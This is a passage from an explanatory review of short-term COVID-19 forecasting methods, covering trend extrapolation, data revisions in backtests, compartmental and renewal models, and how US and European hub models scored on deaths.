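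1. The program replaces a negative count with the count from the same weekday a week earlier, multiplied by the latest weekly growth. It then scales down all earlier counts so that the total stays correct.
2. It decides whether a zero on the latest day is real. If the previous week's average makes a zero very unlikely, the program treats the report as missing and starts the forecast from the day before. For earlier gaps, such as weekends without reports, it spreads the next report evenly over the missing days and the reporting day.
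3. It splits the daily counts into a slow trend, a weekly pattern and a remainder, using local regressions that give outliers little weight. It does this separately in overlapping six-week windows, so that the weekly pattern can change, and blends the results. It then moves the excess cases from outliers into the recent past and estimates the trend again.
4. It extends the latest slope of the trend for seven days. A rising trend continues as a straight line, which avoids runaway growth, and a falling one continues at a constant percentage rate, which avoids negative counts.
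5. It sets the prediction intervals from the errors of its own forecasts over roughly the previous 40 days.

The forecast is hardly more complex than the straight line at the start of this section. Nearly all the work is in estimating a slope that weekends and backlogs have not distorted.

The researchers tested case forecasts from April 2020 to December 2021 (the paper gives the end date as December 2022, but its final data are from 10 January 2022). For each day, they used only the data available at the time. They chose 80 countries with frequent reports and few outliers for the main test and scored another 101 separately. The table shows the number of countries where the method beat the naive baseline.

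| Measure | 80 regular reporters | 101 irregular reporters |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute error | 72 | 42 |
| Median absolute error | 66 | 29 |
| Weighted interval score | 71 | 63 |

The method had a lower mean absolute error than the baseline in 114 of the 181 countries (63%). This figure is a fairer summary of a worldwide method than the 90% for countries that reported regularly. Many of the countries that reported irregularly had few cases, and their official counts were so uneven that even a perfect estimate of the trend could miss the next reported number. The baseline also did better when the trend was nearly flat, with a growth rate within 3% of zero. In the United States, the method's error was 25% lower than the baseline's.

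Krymova and colleagues also compared their forecasts with those of the European hub's ensemble and five other models in 31 countries, from April to December 2021. One week ahead, their method had the best weighted interval score in 8 countries and was among the best three in 25, while the ensemble was among the best three in all 31. The comparison included only models with forecasts for every country in a large common set of weeks, so it provides little information about the rest of the hub. The results show that a plain extrapolation can compete with more elaborate models once the data are clean.

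### Why revised data flatter a model

Researchers often test a new model on past data, which is called a backtest. Suppose an authority first publishes 500 cases for a holiday week and later corrects this to 700, and the next week also has 700 cases. A forecaster who used the latest count at the time to predict the next week would have been 200 too low. A backtest of the same method today would use the corrected count, predict 700 and show no error.

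An archive of the data as first published solves this problem. The archive behind *An open repository of real-time COVID-19 indicators* records both the day each number describes and the day it was published. A researcher can request the data as of 28 September 2020 and receive only what was public that day. A model trained on the archive can also account for how unreliable the newest counts usually are. Economists have long used such archives. *Forecasting* (2020) describes one at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and warns that testing a model on revised data may exaggerate its performance.

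The size of the advantage depends on how much each input is revised. In the test by McDonald and colleagues, the two measures of COVID-like symptoms from medical claims performed about equally well on final data, but the one with smaller revisions was clearly better on the data available at the time. A researcher using only the final data could easily have picked the worse one.

Google researchers reported in *Nature* in 2026 that an AI system that writes forecasting software had beaten the CDC's ensemble at forecasting hospital admissions for the 2024/25 season. Its average weighted interval score was 25.9 against the ensemble's 29.1, or 11% better. But the ensemble's forecasts were made in real time, while the new system used revised data. In *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, Bracher and Funk (2026) sorted the forecasts by how much the authorities later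 changed the latest count.

| Later change to the latest count | Share of forecasts | System's score divided by the ensemble's |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1% | 20% | 1.00 |
| 1% to 5% | 21% | 0.92 |
| 5% to 10% | 20% | 0.95 |
| 10% to 25% | 22% | 0.90 |
| Over 25% | 18% | 0.69 |

Bracher and Funk attribute virtually the whole gain to the revisions. The system had no advantage where the count barely changed, and nine of the 1,430 combinations of state and week produced a fifth of the total difference. The 8% gain in the second row fits this explanation less well, but percentages can be misleading in small states. For the 60% or so of forecasts where the count later changed by at most 10 admissions, the system was only 2% better. Running the same system on archived data would settle the question more directly.

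The system may still forecast well. A revised version submitted forecasts in real time in 2025/26 and came first for all three diseases it covered. Researchers can also choose to use final data deliberately. *Assessing the utility of COVID-19 case reports as a leading indicator* uses them to find out how much case counts could help in an ideal setting, which is reasonable as long as nobody compares the scores with those of real forecasts.

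Bracher and Funk recommend testing new models in real time, because researchers who work with past data regularly fail to reconstruct what was known when the hubs collected their forecasts. Real-time tests also avoid a problem that even a perfect archive can't fix, which is that someone who designs a model in 2026 already knows how the waves of 2020 and 2021 developed.

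## What does a mechanistic model add over a few weeks?

A mechanistic model calculates growth from how often people infect each other, how long they stay infectious and how many people can still catch the virus. Over two weeks, these usually change so little that its forecast nearly matches a simple regression's. The mechanistic model is better mainly when the forecaster knows of a change that the counts don't yet reflect.

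### The SIR and SEIR equations

The basic compartmental model, called SIR, divides a population of $N$ people into susceptible ($S$), infectious ($I$) and recovered ($R$):

$$\frac{dS}{dt}=-\beta\frac{SI}{N},\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\beta\frac{SI}{N}-\gamma I,\qquad \frac{dR}{dt}=\gamma I$$

The transmission rate $\beta$ is the number of people that one infectious person would infect per day if everyone were susceptible. People stay infectious for $1/\gamma$ days on average, where $\gamma$ is the recovery rate. With $\beta=0.3$ and $\gamma=0.2$, an infectious person infects 0.3 people a day for five days, or 1.5 in total. If a fifth of the population is immune, that drops to 1.2.

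The SEIR model adds a compartment $E$ for exposed people, who have caught the virus but can't pass it on yet:

$$\frac{dE}{dt}=\beta\frac{SI}{N}-\sigma E,\qquad \frac{dI}{dt}=\sigma E-\gamma I$$

The average time in this compartment is $1/\sigma$ days. If it is four days and a fifth of the population is immune, the epidemic settles into growth of 2.1% a day, compared with 4% in the SIR model. But if cases are growing by 4% a day, fitting the SEIR model to that growth gives a higher $\beta$, about 0.35. The extra compartment therefore changes the estimated transmission rate much more than the forecast.

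### Why the short forecast is log-linear

The SIR equation for infectious people can also take this form:

$$\frac{dI}{dt}=\left(\beta\frac{S}{N}-\gamma\right)I$$

While $S/N$ barely changes, the bracket is a constant growth rate, and the solution is

$$I(t+h)=I(t)\,e^{(\beta S/N-\gamma)h}$$

On a log scale this is a straight line, as in the constant-growth regression. If testing finds a constant share of infections after a constant delay, reported cases grow at the same rate as infections.

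With $\beta=0.3$, $\gamma=0.2$ and $S/N=0.8$, infections grow at a rate of 0.04 per day, or 1.75-fold in two weeks. *Estimation of time-varying reproduction numbers underlying epidemiological processes* (2020) gives the same model in daily steps. Each day, the number of infectious people is multiplied by $1+\beta-\gamma-\beta(1-S/N)$, where $1-S/N$ is the share of people no longer susceptible. With these values, the daily factor is 1.1 − 0.06 = 1.04.

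Growth slows as people catch the virus and leave the susceptible group. If a share $a$ of the population catches it, spread evenly over the $h$ days of the forecast, the average susceptible share is lower by $a/2$ and the growth factor becomes

$$e^{(\beta S/N-\gamma)h-\beta ah/2}$$

| Share infected during the forecast | Growth, two-week forecast | Growth, four-week forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.75-fold | 3.06-fold |
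| 1% | 1.71-fold | 2.94-fold |
| 5% | 1.58-fold | 2.48-fold |
| 10% | 1.42-fold | 2.01-fold |

If 1% of people catch the virus in two weeks, the mechanistic forecast is 2% below the extrapolation, which is less than the usual noise in weekly counts. If the authorities detect a quarter of infections, that 1% is 250 reported cases per 100,000 people over the two weeks. Only a very large wave infects 10% in that time. New infections slow a little more than the table suggests, because each infectious person also meets fewer susceptible people. In the two-week forecasts, new infections grow 1.69-fold with 1% infected and 1.24-fold with 10%.

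A small change in behaviour can matter more than all this, and the SIR equations can't predict it. If people cut their contacts so that $\beta$ falls by 10% on the day of the forecast, the number of infectious people grows only 1.25-fold in two weeks, even if the susceptible share stays at 80%.

### The renewal equation

The renewal equation in CDC's *Model overview*, which describes a model that also uses wastewater data, amounts to

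$$I_t=\mathcal R_t\,\big(g_1I_{t-1}+g_2I_{t-2}+\dots+g_nI_{t-n}\big)$$

Here $I_t$ is the number of new infections per person on day $t$, and $\mathcal R_t$ is the reproduction number. The weight $g_k$ is the share of onward infections that happen $k$ days after someone caught the virus, and the weights together describe the generation interval. A constant reproduction number again gives a constant growth rate. For example, if everyone infects others exactly five days after catching the virus and the reproduction number is 1.2, new infections rise by 20% every five days and are 1.67 times as high after two weeks.

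*A comparison of short-term probabilistic forecasts for the incidence of COVID-19* (Banholzer, Mellan and colleagues, 2023) describes two widely used programs based on this equation. EpiEstim assumes that the reproduction number was constant over a recent window, such as seven days. It compares the new cases in the window with the number expected if each infected person had infected one other. If 1,000 cases were expected and 1,200 occurred, the estimate is close to 1.2. The program treats cases as infections shifted by a constant delay and doesn't adjust for weekdays. To forecast, Banholzer and colleagues drew many plausible reproduction numbers and generation intervals (with a mean of about four days) and ran the equation forward for each.

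EpiNow2 estimates unseen infections. It lets the reproduction number vary smoothly or in weekly steps, spreads the infections over uncertain delays to get the expected number of reports for each day, and adjusts that number for the day of the week. It can also reduce transmission as the susceptible share falls, an effect that the plain renewal equation does not separate from $\mathcal R_t$. Banholzer and colleagues found that statistical models forecast cases at least as well as either program.

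### Fitting to reported counts

To fit a mechanistic model, the forecaster chooses trial values for the transmission rate and the starting number of infections, runs the model through the past and converts its infections into expected reports:

$$c_t=p\sum_k d_k\,I_{t-k}$$

Here $I_t$ is again the number of new infections on day $t$, $p$ is the share of infections that testing finds and $d_k$ is the share of those that appear in the counts $k$ days after infection. The program repeatedly adjusts the trial values until the expected reports agree well with the real ones. A Bayesian program keeps many sets of values that fit about equally well and runs each forward to get a range of forecasts.

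The delays usually come from other studies. *Estimating and forecasting the burden and spread of Colombia's SARS-CoV2 first wave*, for example, assumes a fixed distribution for the time from infection to report. If this time is about a week, a change in transmission during the last few days does not yet show in the data, so fitting the model cannot reveal it.

A constant detected share $p$ has little effect on estimated growth, but it changes the estimate of how many people are immune. Suppose a region of one million people has reported 50,000 cases. Then 10% of people have had the virus if testing finds half of infections, and 25% have if it finds a fifth. These two assumptions can give almost the same forecast for next week but very different forecasts for the size of the wave.

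The forecaster must also make an assumption about how people will behave. Most teams assumed no change, although the US hub asked for forecasts that accounted for all possible changes. *Accuracy of US CDC COVID-19 forecasting models* (Chharia, Jeevan and colleagues, 2024) lists some exceptions. A team at UCLA raised contact rates as states reopened. Columbia University submitted separate versions for unchanged, low, moderate and high transmission, and another that used the scenario the team found most plausible that week.

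### UMass-MechBayes

*Real-Time Mechanistic Bayesian Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (Gibson, Reich and Sheldon, 2020) describes UMass-MechBayes, a model from the University of Massachusetts Amherst. It is an SEIR model with two more compartments, one for people who will die and one for those who have died. The researchers fitted it separately to each state's daily cases and deaths. Their prior assumptions were an exposed period of about four days, an infectious period of about two days (because people isolate once they feel ill) and a death rate of 1%, with death about 25 days after the infectious period.

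The transmission rate can change every day, typically by around 20%, so the model can follow almost any change in growth. For the forecast, the researchers average the rate over the last ten days and hold it constant. This average works much like the fitting window in a regression. In the fitted model, the logarithm of deaths follows a nearly straight line over short periods, and the slope changes occasionally.

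The detection rate for cases starts at about 30% and also drifts. Gibson and colleagues found that the data barely determined this rate and that short-term forecasts hardly depended on it. They expected it to matter more once much of the population was immune.

They also tested simpler versions of the model on past data. The full model's mean absolute error was 28 deaths. Leaving out the case data raised it to 37.5, and using cases with a fixed detection rate raised it to 135. Cases therefore helped to predict deaths only when the ratio of cases to deaths could change, and the same is true in a regression. All three versions kept the transmission equations, so comparing them doesn't measure how much those equations contributed.

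The flexible transmission rate made the model sensitive to faulty data. New Jersey reported nearly 1,600 deaths on 25 June 2020, when it began to include probable COVID-19 deaths. The model would have fitted such a jump as a surge in transmission, so the team spread documented backlogs over other days by hand. For Florida, the four-week forecast of 25 July 2020 was 2,861 deaths too high. The researchers attribute this to an overestimate of current growth, possibly made worse by reporting problems. A log-linear regression can also forecast too many deaths when it overestimates current growth.

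### Karlen-pypm

Dean Karlen, a physicist at the University of Victoria in Canada, took nearly the opposite approach to changes in transmission in *Characterizing the spread of CoViD-19* (2020). The transmission rate in Karlen's model stays constant for long periods and changes on only a few dates. The model moves forward one day at a time, and people pass from one group to the next after a delay with a chosen mean and spread, such as five days from infection to becoming contagious. Two changes in the transmission rate and one reporting anomaly were enough to describe the first 110 days in Ontario.

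The model holds transmission constant for long periods, so it is much less likely to treat a noisy week as a new trend, but it may be slow to detect a real one. The model adds announced backlogs directly to the reported cases, so they don't create false infections. It treats a local outbreak, such as one in a meat-packing plant, as a single burst of infections that leaves the general transmission rate unchanged.

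Karlen fits the model to running totals, which can make the uncertainty look too small. He avoids this by simulating many epidemics with realistic noise, fitting the model to each and measuring how much the estimates vary. As a check, he compared growth in 13 German states between two periods under the same lockdown. The differences were about as large as the simulations predicted.

### LANL-GrowthRate

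According to Castro, Fairchild and colleagues (2021), in *COFFEE*, the number of new cases on day $t$ in the Los Alamos model is

$$\kappa_t\times\frac{S_{t-1}}{S_0}\times C_{t-1}$$

where $C$ is the running total of cases and $S/S_0$ is the share of the initially susceptible people who are still susceptible. Nobody recovers in this model. While that share is close to 1, $\kappa_t$ is the daily growth rate of the running total, the same quantity that Harvey and Kattuman use. The program fits a straight line with weekday effects to a transformed $\kappa_t$, which for small values is almost its logarithm. This part of the forecast is therefore close to a Gompertz curve.

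The forecast then moves gradually from this trend towards a constant number of daily cases. Castro and colleagues assume that people become more careful when cases rise and less careful when they fall. To set the speed of this change, the program fits the trend to four weeks of data, tries many settings on the next two weeks and gives more weight to the settings with smaller errors. It then refits the trend to the latest four weeks and simulates the forecast.

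The depletion of susceptible people hardly slows the growth of cases in these forecasts. The program assumes that 40% to 70% of the population can ever become cases, and it subtracts only reported cases from that group. In the region with 50,000 reported cases per million, an assumption of 55% leaves 91% of the group susceptible. If the authorities had found only a quarter of infections, subtracting all infections would leave 64%. The model's assumption about how people respond to rising cases probably affects the forecast more than its transmission equation does.

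To forecast deaths, the program divides daily deaths by the average number of cases over the previous one to five weeks, fits a trend to this ratio and keeps it between a floor and a ceiling.

### When mechanism can help

In a wave large enough to infect several percent of people within weeks, a transmission model can predict a slowdown before it shows in the counts. Vaccination can also slow growth, and its effect is easier to foresee because the authorities know roughly how many doses they will give. If vaccines make another 0.5% of the population immune every day in the example above, infections grow 1.51-fold in two weeks instead of 1.75-fold, and 1.70-fold in four weeks instead of 3.06-fold. A regression accounts for the immunity gained so far, but not for the further slowdown as immunity rises.

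Total cases can fall while a new variant is spreading. Karlen (2022), in *Applying Particle Physics to COVID-19 Modelling*, estimated that in Florida in early 2021 the original strains were declining by 4% a day while the Alpha variant was growing by 3%. If there were 700 daily cases of the original strains and 300 of Alpha, the total would be falling by 1.9% a day. Continuing that trend would give about 585 daily cases after four weeks. Projecting the strains separately would give about 910, and the total would be rising by then.

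This gain comes from knowing the variant's share of cases, and two separate growth rates are enough to use that information. Without variant data, the explanation is much less certain. Karlen also fitted the Florida cases without Alpha, by assuming instead that measures against the virus had changed.

A known policy change can make an even larger difference. If a closure cuts $\beta$ by 20% today and cases take a week to appear in the counts, the SIR example gives another week of 4% daily growth and then a decline of 0.8% a day. After four weeks, cases are only 12% higher than today, whereas they would have tripled under the old trend.

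But the forecaster has to supply the 20%. Germany relaxed its lockdown on 6 May 2020, and Karlen estimated that this had raised daily growth by 1.45 percentage points (standard error 0.35), which would increase cases by about half over four weeks. The estimate used data up to 25 June, so forecasters did not have it in early May.

When such a number is unknown, a scenario may be more useful than a forecast. In December 2021, before Omicron was spreading widely in British Columbia, a group of modelers there showed what would happen if its cases grew by 7% or 17% a day. Over four weeks, unchecked growth at those rates would multiply cases by 6.6 or 81. The COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub collects longer projections of this kind to compare possible futures. Plank, Hendy and colleagues (2022) write in *Using mechanistic model-based inference to understand and project epidemic dynamics* that simple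 statistical models are usually used for short-term forecasts and mechanistic models for comparing longer-term scenarios.

### When it can hurt

A mechanistic model can become useless if it leaves out an important process. The University of Georgia stopped updating its forecasts on 12 July 2021 because its model did not include vaccination, according to CEID's *COVID‑19 forecasts for the US by State*. IHME's *COVID-19 model update* (2021) describes a complete redesign in December 2021, made because the old model could not include waning immunity or differences in protection between variants. A regression needs no such redesign, but it can't predict these changes either.

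Extra detail also creates more places for mistakes. Karlen's April 2022 model of Alberta predicted that hospital admissions were close to their peak, but immunity in the model was growing too fast. He had meant to assume that the BA.2 variant caused symptoms 60% as often as Delta, but the model used 40%. With fewer symptoms per infection, the model needed more infections to explain the same data, so it gave too many people immunity. The Manitoba model used the intended value and predicted the peak well.

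A model can include the right processes and still make wrong assumptions about how people will behave. Karlen's projection for British Columbia of 16 June 2021 included vaccination but assumed a constant transmission rate through August. The province reopened further on 1 July, and cases soon rose above the projection. Errors of this kind grow with the forecast horizon. Adiga and colleagues describe an agent-based study of Sweden that predicted a median of 96,000 deaths under the country's strategy in spring 2020, but fewer than 5,000 people had died by 18 June.

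Some parameters cannot be determined from case counts. Karlen fitted the same Ontario data with different assumptions about how long people take to become contagious and how long they then infect others. The table shows five of these fits, for the rapid growth in March 2020 and the later decline.

| Days until contagious | Days contagious | Transmission rate, March | Daily growth, March | Transmission rate, decline | Daily growth, decline |
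|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 0.52 | 19.2% | 0.135 | −2.0% |
| 5 | 7 | 0.63 | 17.7% | 0.128 | −1.9% |
| 7 | 7 | 0.76 | 16.0% | 0.119 | −1.4% |
| 5 | 5 | 0.78 | 17.4% | 0.179 | −2.2% |
| 5 | 9 | 0.57 | 18.2% | 0.099 | −1.6% |

The estimated transmission rate for March varies by half, while growth stays between 16% and 19% a day. This variation matters little for a forecast that only continues the current trend, because that forecast depends on the growth rate, but it is serious for policy questions. In a simulated epidemic where transmission fell fourfold, Karlen found that plausible assumptions about these periods gave estimates of the fall ranging from 2.9-fold to 6.3-fold. A government deciding how far it could relax its measures would get very different answers from models that fit the same cases.

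## How did the two kinds of model score on deaths?

The US hub collected forecasts of weekly deaths from both regressions and epidemic models. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* scores 28 of these models over 79 weeks, from late April 2020 to late October 2021. The two best individual models were epidemic models, but so was one of the worst. Scores also varied widely among regressions and fitted curves.

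### Scores in the 50 states

The forecasts covered 55 locations: the 50 states, the country as a whole, the District of Columbia and three territories. The main comparison uses only the states and averages over forecasts one to four weeks ahead. Eighteen models, including the hub's own ensemble, had a relative WIS below 1, which means they beat the naive baseline. The table shows a selection.

| Kind of model | Model | Relative WIS | Coverage of 95% intervals |
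|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | COVIDhub-ensemble | 0.61 | 90% |
| Mechanistic | UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 93% |
| Mechanistic | Karlen-pypm | 0.64 | 86% |
| Mechanistic | UCLA-SuEIR | 1.37 | 31% |
| Epidemic model with regression | USC-SI_kJalpha | 0.75 | 52% |
| Epidemic model with regression | LANL-GrowthRate | 0.85 | 83% |
| Autoregression | CMU-TimeSeries | 0.78 | 77% |
| Ridge regression | UMich-RidgeTfReg | 1.18 | 63% |
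| Fitted curve | RobertWalraven-ESG | 1.13 | 51% |
| Naive baseline | COVIDhub-baseline | 1.00 | 88% |

UCLA-SuEIR had more than twice the error of UMass-MechBayes, although both are compartmental models. Among the regressions, UMich-RidgeTfReg had about 50% more error than CMU-TimeSeries. The gap between the best mechanistic model and the best regression in the table is much smaller, at about 19%. UMass-MechBayes and Karlen-pypm still clearly outperformed the regressions, but knowing only that a model was mechanistic was not enough to predict whether it would beat the baseline.

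IHME's transmission model, which replaced its bell-curve model, had a relative WIS of 0.79, about the same as the autoregression. The IHME transmission model's 95% intervals contained only 59% of outcomes.

Some models had good central forecasts but scored worse than the baseline because of their prediction intervals. Covid19Sim-Simulator had a mean absolute error 15% below the baseline's, but its WIS was 2% worse because only 34% of outcomes fell inside its 95% intervals. RobertWalraven-ESG also had a slightly lower absolute error than the baseline. Epiforecasts-ensemble1 had the worst relative WIS, 3.17. Its intervals covered 87% of outcomes, but its absolute error was 2.7 times the baseline's, so a fairly small number of very large errors probably raised its average.

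Extra data did not guarantee a good score either. Of the seven individual models with a relative WIS of 0.75 or lower, four used data beyond reported cases, hospitalizations and deaths, such as mobility or demographics, and the other three did about as well without it.

### One week and four weeks ahead

Models beat the baseline more often at longer horizons, even though their errors grew. The next table uses average WIS, which does not adjust for weeks or places that a model skipped.

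| | One week ahead | Four weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Models with a lower average WIS than the baseline | 11 | 19 |
| Average WIS of the baseline | 35.8 | 70.1 |
| Average WIS of the best model | 24.9 | 39.9 |
| Advantage of the best model | 30% | 43% |

If deaths in a state grow by 10% every week, a forecast that repeats the latest count will be 9% too low after one week and 32% too low after four. Late reports or chance can easily move a weekly state count by 9%, so knowing the trend helps little in forecasting next week's number. After four weeks, the growth is much larger than this noise.

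Averaged over the teams that forecast all 50 states, four-week forecasts had about 76% more error than one-week forecasts. They still beat the baseline more often than one-week forecasts did, because the baseline's error grew even faster. Beating the baseline at four weeks therefore doesn't show that a forecast is accurate.

### Intervals that were too narrow

Half of the 28 models had 95% intervals that contained fewer than 80% of the outcomes. The 95% intervals from UCLA-SuEIR, PSI-DRAFT and Covid19Sim-Simulator contained about a third. Only the ensemble, UMass-MechBayes and UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM reached 90%, and UCSD_NEU-DeepGLEAM's 50% intervals were much too wide, containing 70% of the outcomes.

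Some models looked erratic because they were overconfident, with prediction intervals that were too narrow. PSI-DRAFT and JHUAPL-Bucky were often in the best quarter of models for a given state and week, and often in the worst quarter.

For most models, coverage hardly changed between one and four weeks ahead. Teams widened their intervals at longer horizons by about as much as their errors grew, so an overconfident model's intervals were already too narrow at one week ahead.

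### Rising and falling waves

The models and the ensemble generally forecast too few deaths while a wave was rising and too many while it was falling. The evaluators looked closely at four waves: the southern states in summer 2020, the upper Midwest in late autumn 2020, Michigan's Alpha wave in spring 2021 and the Delta wave in summer 2021. In North Dakota and Florida, the ensemble's 95% intervals contained fewer than 80% of the outcomes during the chosen waves. In Louisiana and Michigan, they contained at least 95%, but only because they were very wide.

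The ensemble's four-week-ahead forecasts had their worst average score for the week ending 5 December 2020, when the winter surge was building. Fifteen of the 26 other models with forecasts for that week scored better.

Picking a model by its record in such weeks favours models that predict sharp changes all the time, because their false alarms in other weeks aren't counted. The evaluators also chose the four waves after seeing the data, so the results are better evidence of a weakness the models shared than of which model was best at turning points.

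### The ensemble's advantage

On average, the ensemble was only slightly better than UMass-MechBayes. Its main advantage was that it rarely did badly. It was the only model to beat the baseline in every location, with relative WIS from 0.4 in New York, New Jersey and Indiana to 0.9 in Vermont, Guam and the US Virgin Islands. Its four-week-ahead forecasts beat the baseline every week, and its one-week-ahead forecasts did so in all but three weeks.

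The ensemble ranked in the top half of the models for more than three quarters of its forecasts, but it had the single best forecast less often than any other model. One would expect this from a median, which always has other forecasts on both sides and so is seldom closest to the outcome or furthest from it.

Following whichever model had the best record so far gave worse forecasts of weekly deaths than taking the median of all models. Taylor and Taylor tested this with the hub's forecasts up to January 2022. For each state and week, they picked the model whose 95% intervals had scored best up to then. The resulting forecasts had an average WIS of 62.0, about 20% worse than the median's 51.6.

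They also scored 27 individual models, and even the best had a WIS 49% worse than the median's. This is hard to reconcile with the hub's evaluation, in which UMass-MechBayes scored only about 3% worse than the ensemble. The two studies cover different periods and average the scores differently, but this does not obviously explain such a large gap. In both studies, no individual model beat the combination overall.

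Taylor and Taylor then made one combination of the compartmental models and another of all the other models. The table gives the improvement in WIS over the mean of all models, so a negative number means a worse score than that mean.

| Models combined | Weekly deaths, mean | Weekly deaths, median | Cumulative deaths, mean | Cumulative deaths, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0% | 7% | 0% | 43% |
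| Compartmental only | 5% | 4% | 40% | 41% |
| Others only | −8% | 4% | −27% | 41% |

The compartmental models look far better when each group's forecasts are combined by taking the mean, but the two groups are practically equal when the median is used, and the median of both groups together gives the best result. The other models probably produced more wild forecasts, which hurt the mean much more than the median, but were otherwise about as good. For national weekly deaths, the median of the compartmental models scored 14% below the mean of all models, while the median of the other models scored 2% below it.

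This comparison is evidence that transmission equations did not make a typical forecast of deaths much better. But it is an imperfect test of regression against mechanistic models, because the "other" group includes neural networks and agent-based simulations as well as time-series models and fitted curves.

### The Euler forecast

None of the regressions in the hub table is as plain as continuing the latest change. Nino Antulov-Fantulin and Lucas Böttcher compared a forecast of that kind with the hub's ensemble. Antulov-Fantulin and Böttcher (2021), in *On the accuracy of short-term COVID-19 fatality forecasts*, call it the Euler forecast, after a method of solving differential equations in small steps. If $y_t$ is the latest weekly count and $\dot y_t$ its rate of change per week, the forecast for $k$ weeks ahead is

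$$\hat y_{t+k}=y_t+k\,\dot y_t$$

If the forecaster calculates the rate of change from the last two counts, this is the same as the straight-line forecast. That rate is very noisy, however, so Antulov-Fantulin and Böttcher first replace the counts with a smoothed series $w$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i (y_i-w_i)^2+\lambda\sum_i (w_i-w_{i-1})^2$$

The first sum keeps the smoothed series close to the data, and the second penalizes changes from week to week. The forecast is then

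$$\hat y_{t+k}=y_t+k\,(w_t-w_{t-1})$$

In their first test they set $\lambda$ to 10, which smooths heavily. For the invented region with 400, 500 and 600 deaths, the smoothed counts are 491, 500 and 509. The forecast for the fourth week is 609, while the straight line gives 700. Even after a long, steady rise, this setting carries forward only about 27% of the weekly change, so the Euler forecast is much closer to the naive baseline than its description suggests.

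The next table gives the sum of the absolute errors, in deaths. The results to January 2022 come from the 2022 version of the paper. The European figures cover the EU, the EFTA countries and the United Kingdom.

| Comparison | Euler forecast | Repeating the latest count | Hub ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, June 2020 to June 2021, one week ahead | 49,925 | 52,660 | 52,885 |
| US, June 2020 to January 2022, one week ahead | 93,645 | 94,108 | 84,870 |
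| Europe, May 2021 to January 2022, one week ahead | 28,769 | 30,353 | 30,942 |
| US, June 2020 to June 2021, four weeks ahead | about 135,000 | not given | 87,717 |

At one week, the Euler forecast beat the American ensemble in the first period by 6% and lost to it by 10% over the longer one. In Europe it had the lower total error, although it was closer than the ensemble in only 36% of the weeks. The ensemble must have won many weeks by a little and lost a few by a lot. (The paper's discussion gives the European ensemble the lower total, which contradicts its own figures.)

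At four weeks the ensemble was clearly better. Its total error was about 35% lower in the first period, and over the longer period the Euler forecast beat it in only 16% of cases. The Euler forecast carries forward about a quarter of the weekly change, so it misses most of a trend that lasts a month.

The one-week results are impressive for a method that takes a few lines of code, but the test was narrow. It covered only totals for large areas, where the counts are much less noisy than in a small state, and left out the prediction intervals. Antulov-Fantulin and Böttcher also appear to have used death counts as later revised, whereas the ensemble's contributors had only the counts as first published. This would give the Euler forecast an advantage of unknown size.

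*Testing the predictive accuracy of COVID-19 forecasts* (Coroneo, Iacone and colleagues, 2023) reached a similar conclusion with a different simple method. No team in the US hub outperformed the study's benchmark one week ahead, but some did at three and four weeks. The benchmark was a second-order polynomial, a curve that can bend once, fitted to the latest five weekly observations, according to an article on VoxEU, a website for economic research. The comparison covered eight teams and two ensembles from June 2020 to March 2021.

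Such a curve is easy to beat at longer horizons. If the latest count is 100 deaths too high, the forecast is 180 too high one week ahead and 626 too high four weeks ahead. The tie at one week is more interesting, but with only 40 weeks of data, a team could have been moderately better than the benchmark without passing a statistical test.

### Scores on cumulative deaths

The hub's first results were for cumulative deaths. For the weeks ending 23 May to 25 July 2020, its ensemble's forecasts of the national total were off by an average of 760 deaths one week ahead and about 2,400 four weeks ahead. The country had reported more than 68,000 deaths by 4 May, so even the larger error was less than 4% of the total.

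It is better to compare the error with the number of new deaths. Between 4 May and 16 August, the total rose to 169,481, increasing by roughly 27,000 every four weeks. An error of 2,400 is about 9% of that increase. That was good for a new disease, though these weeks included no surge like the following winter's.

The intervals from this period also looked well calibrated, partly because of rounding. The 95% intervals contained 87% to 90% of the death totals as submitted, and 92% to 96% after the hub's researchers rounded the ends outward to whole numbers. Most of the affected forecasts were for weeks without a new death, when an interval could start a fraction above the unchanged total and so miss it.

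In August 2020, *A Comparison of Aggregation Methods for Probabilistic Forecasts of COVID-19 Mortality* (Taylor and Taylor, 2020) compared ways of combining 36 teams' forecasts of cumulative deaths. About half of the teams used compartmental models. The simple average worked well in the states with the most deaths, while the median and some trimmed averages, which discard extreme forecasts, did better elsewhere. Only two teams had forecasts for every state and week, and neither did as well as the better combinations.

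Over the longer period to January 2022, extreme forecasts became a much bigger problem. The median's WIS for running totals was 9% better than the mean's in the first half of that study and 66% better in the second. The mean is therefore a poor benchmark for individual models. Four of 25 models beat the mean on WIS, but none beat the median. Sudden jumps in states' records may have caused some of these forecasts, but Taylor and Taylor's conclusions stayed the same when they left out eight states with noticeable changes in reporting.

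### A check of calibration in 2021

*A retrospective assessment of COVID-19 model performance in the USA* (Colonna, Nane and colleagues, 2022) judged the models more harshly than the hub's evaluators did. It compared 22 individual models' four-week forecasts of weekly deaths, using only the 1,572 combinations of state and week that all of them had forecast, so it did not need to adjust for skipped weeks.

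Their main test uses five quantiles of each forecast (5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95%). These divide the possible outcomes into six ranges, which should contain 5%, 20%, 25%, 25%, 20% and 5% of the outcomes. If $p_k$ are these expected shares, $s_k$ the observed ones and $J$ the number of weeks, the test statistic is

$$2J\sum_{k=1}^{6}s_k\ln\frac{s_k}{p_k}$$

The test statistic is zero when the shares match and grows as they diverge. The calibration score is the probability of getting a statistic at least as large as the one observed if the model's stated probabilities were right. Colonna and colleagues treated a score below 0.05 as a failure, and 16 of the 22 models had a median score across the states below 0.05.

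With about 32 weeks per state, the test is not very strict. A model whose 90% intervals contained only 70% of the outcomes would still pass, with a score of about 0.08, if its misses were evenly split between high and low. However, the test assumes that the weeks are independent, and four-week forecasts made in successive weeks tend to miss in the same direction, especially during a wave. The true number of failures is therefore probably somewhat lower than 16.

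Two of the four models with the best central forecasts were in the bottom third for their probability forecasts. Five of the six models that passed the calibration test also had the least informative forecasts, meaning their intervals were wide.

Surprisingly, the naive baseline beat 17 of the 22 models in central accuracy and had the third-best combined score for calibration and informativeness. In the hub's evaluation, however, most models beat the baseline.

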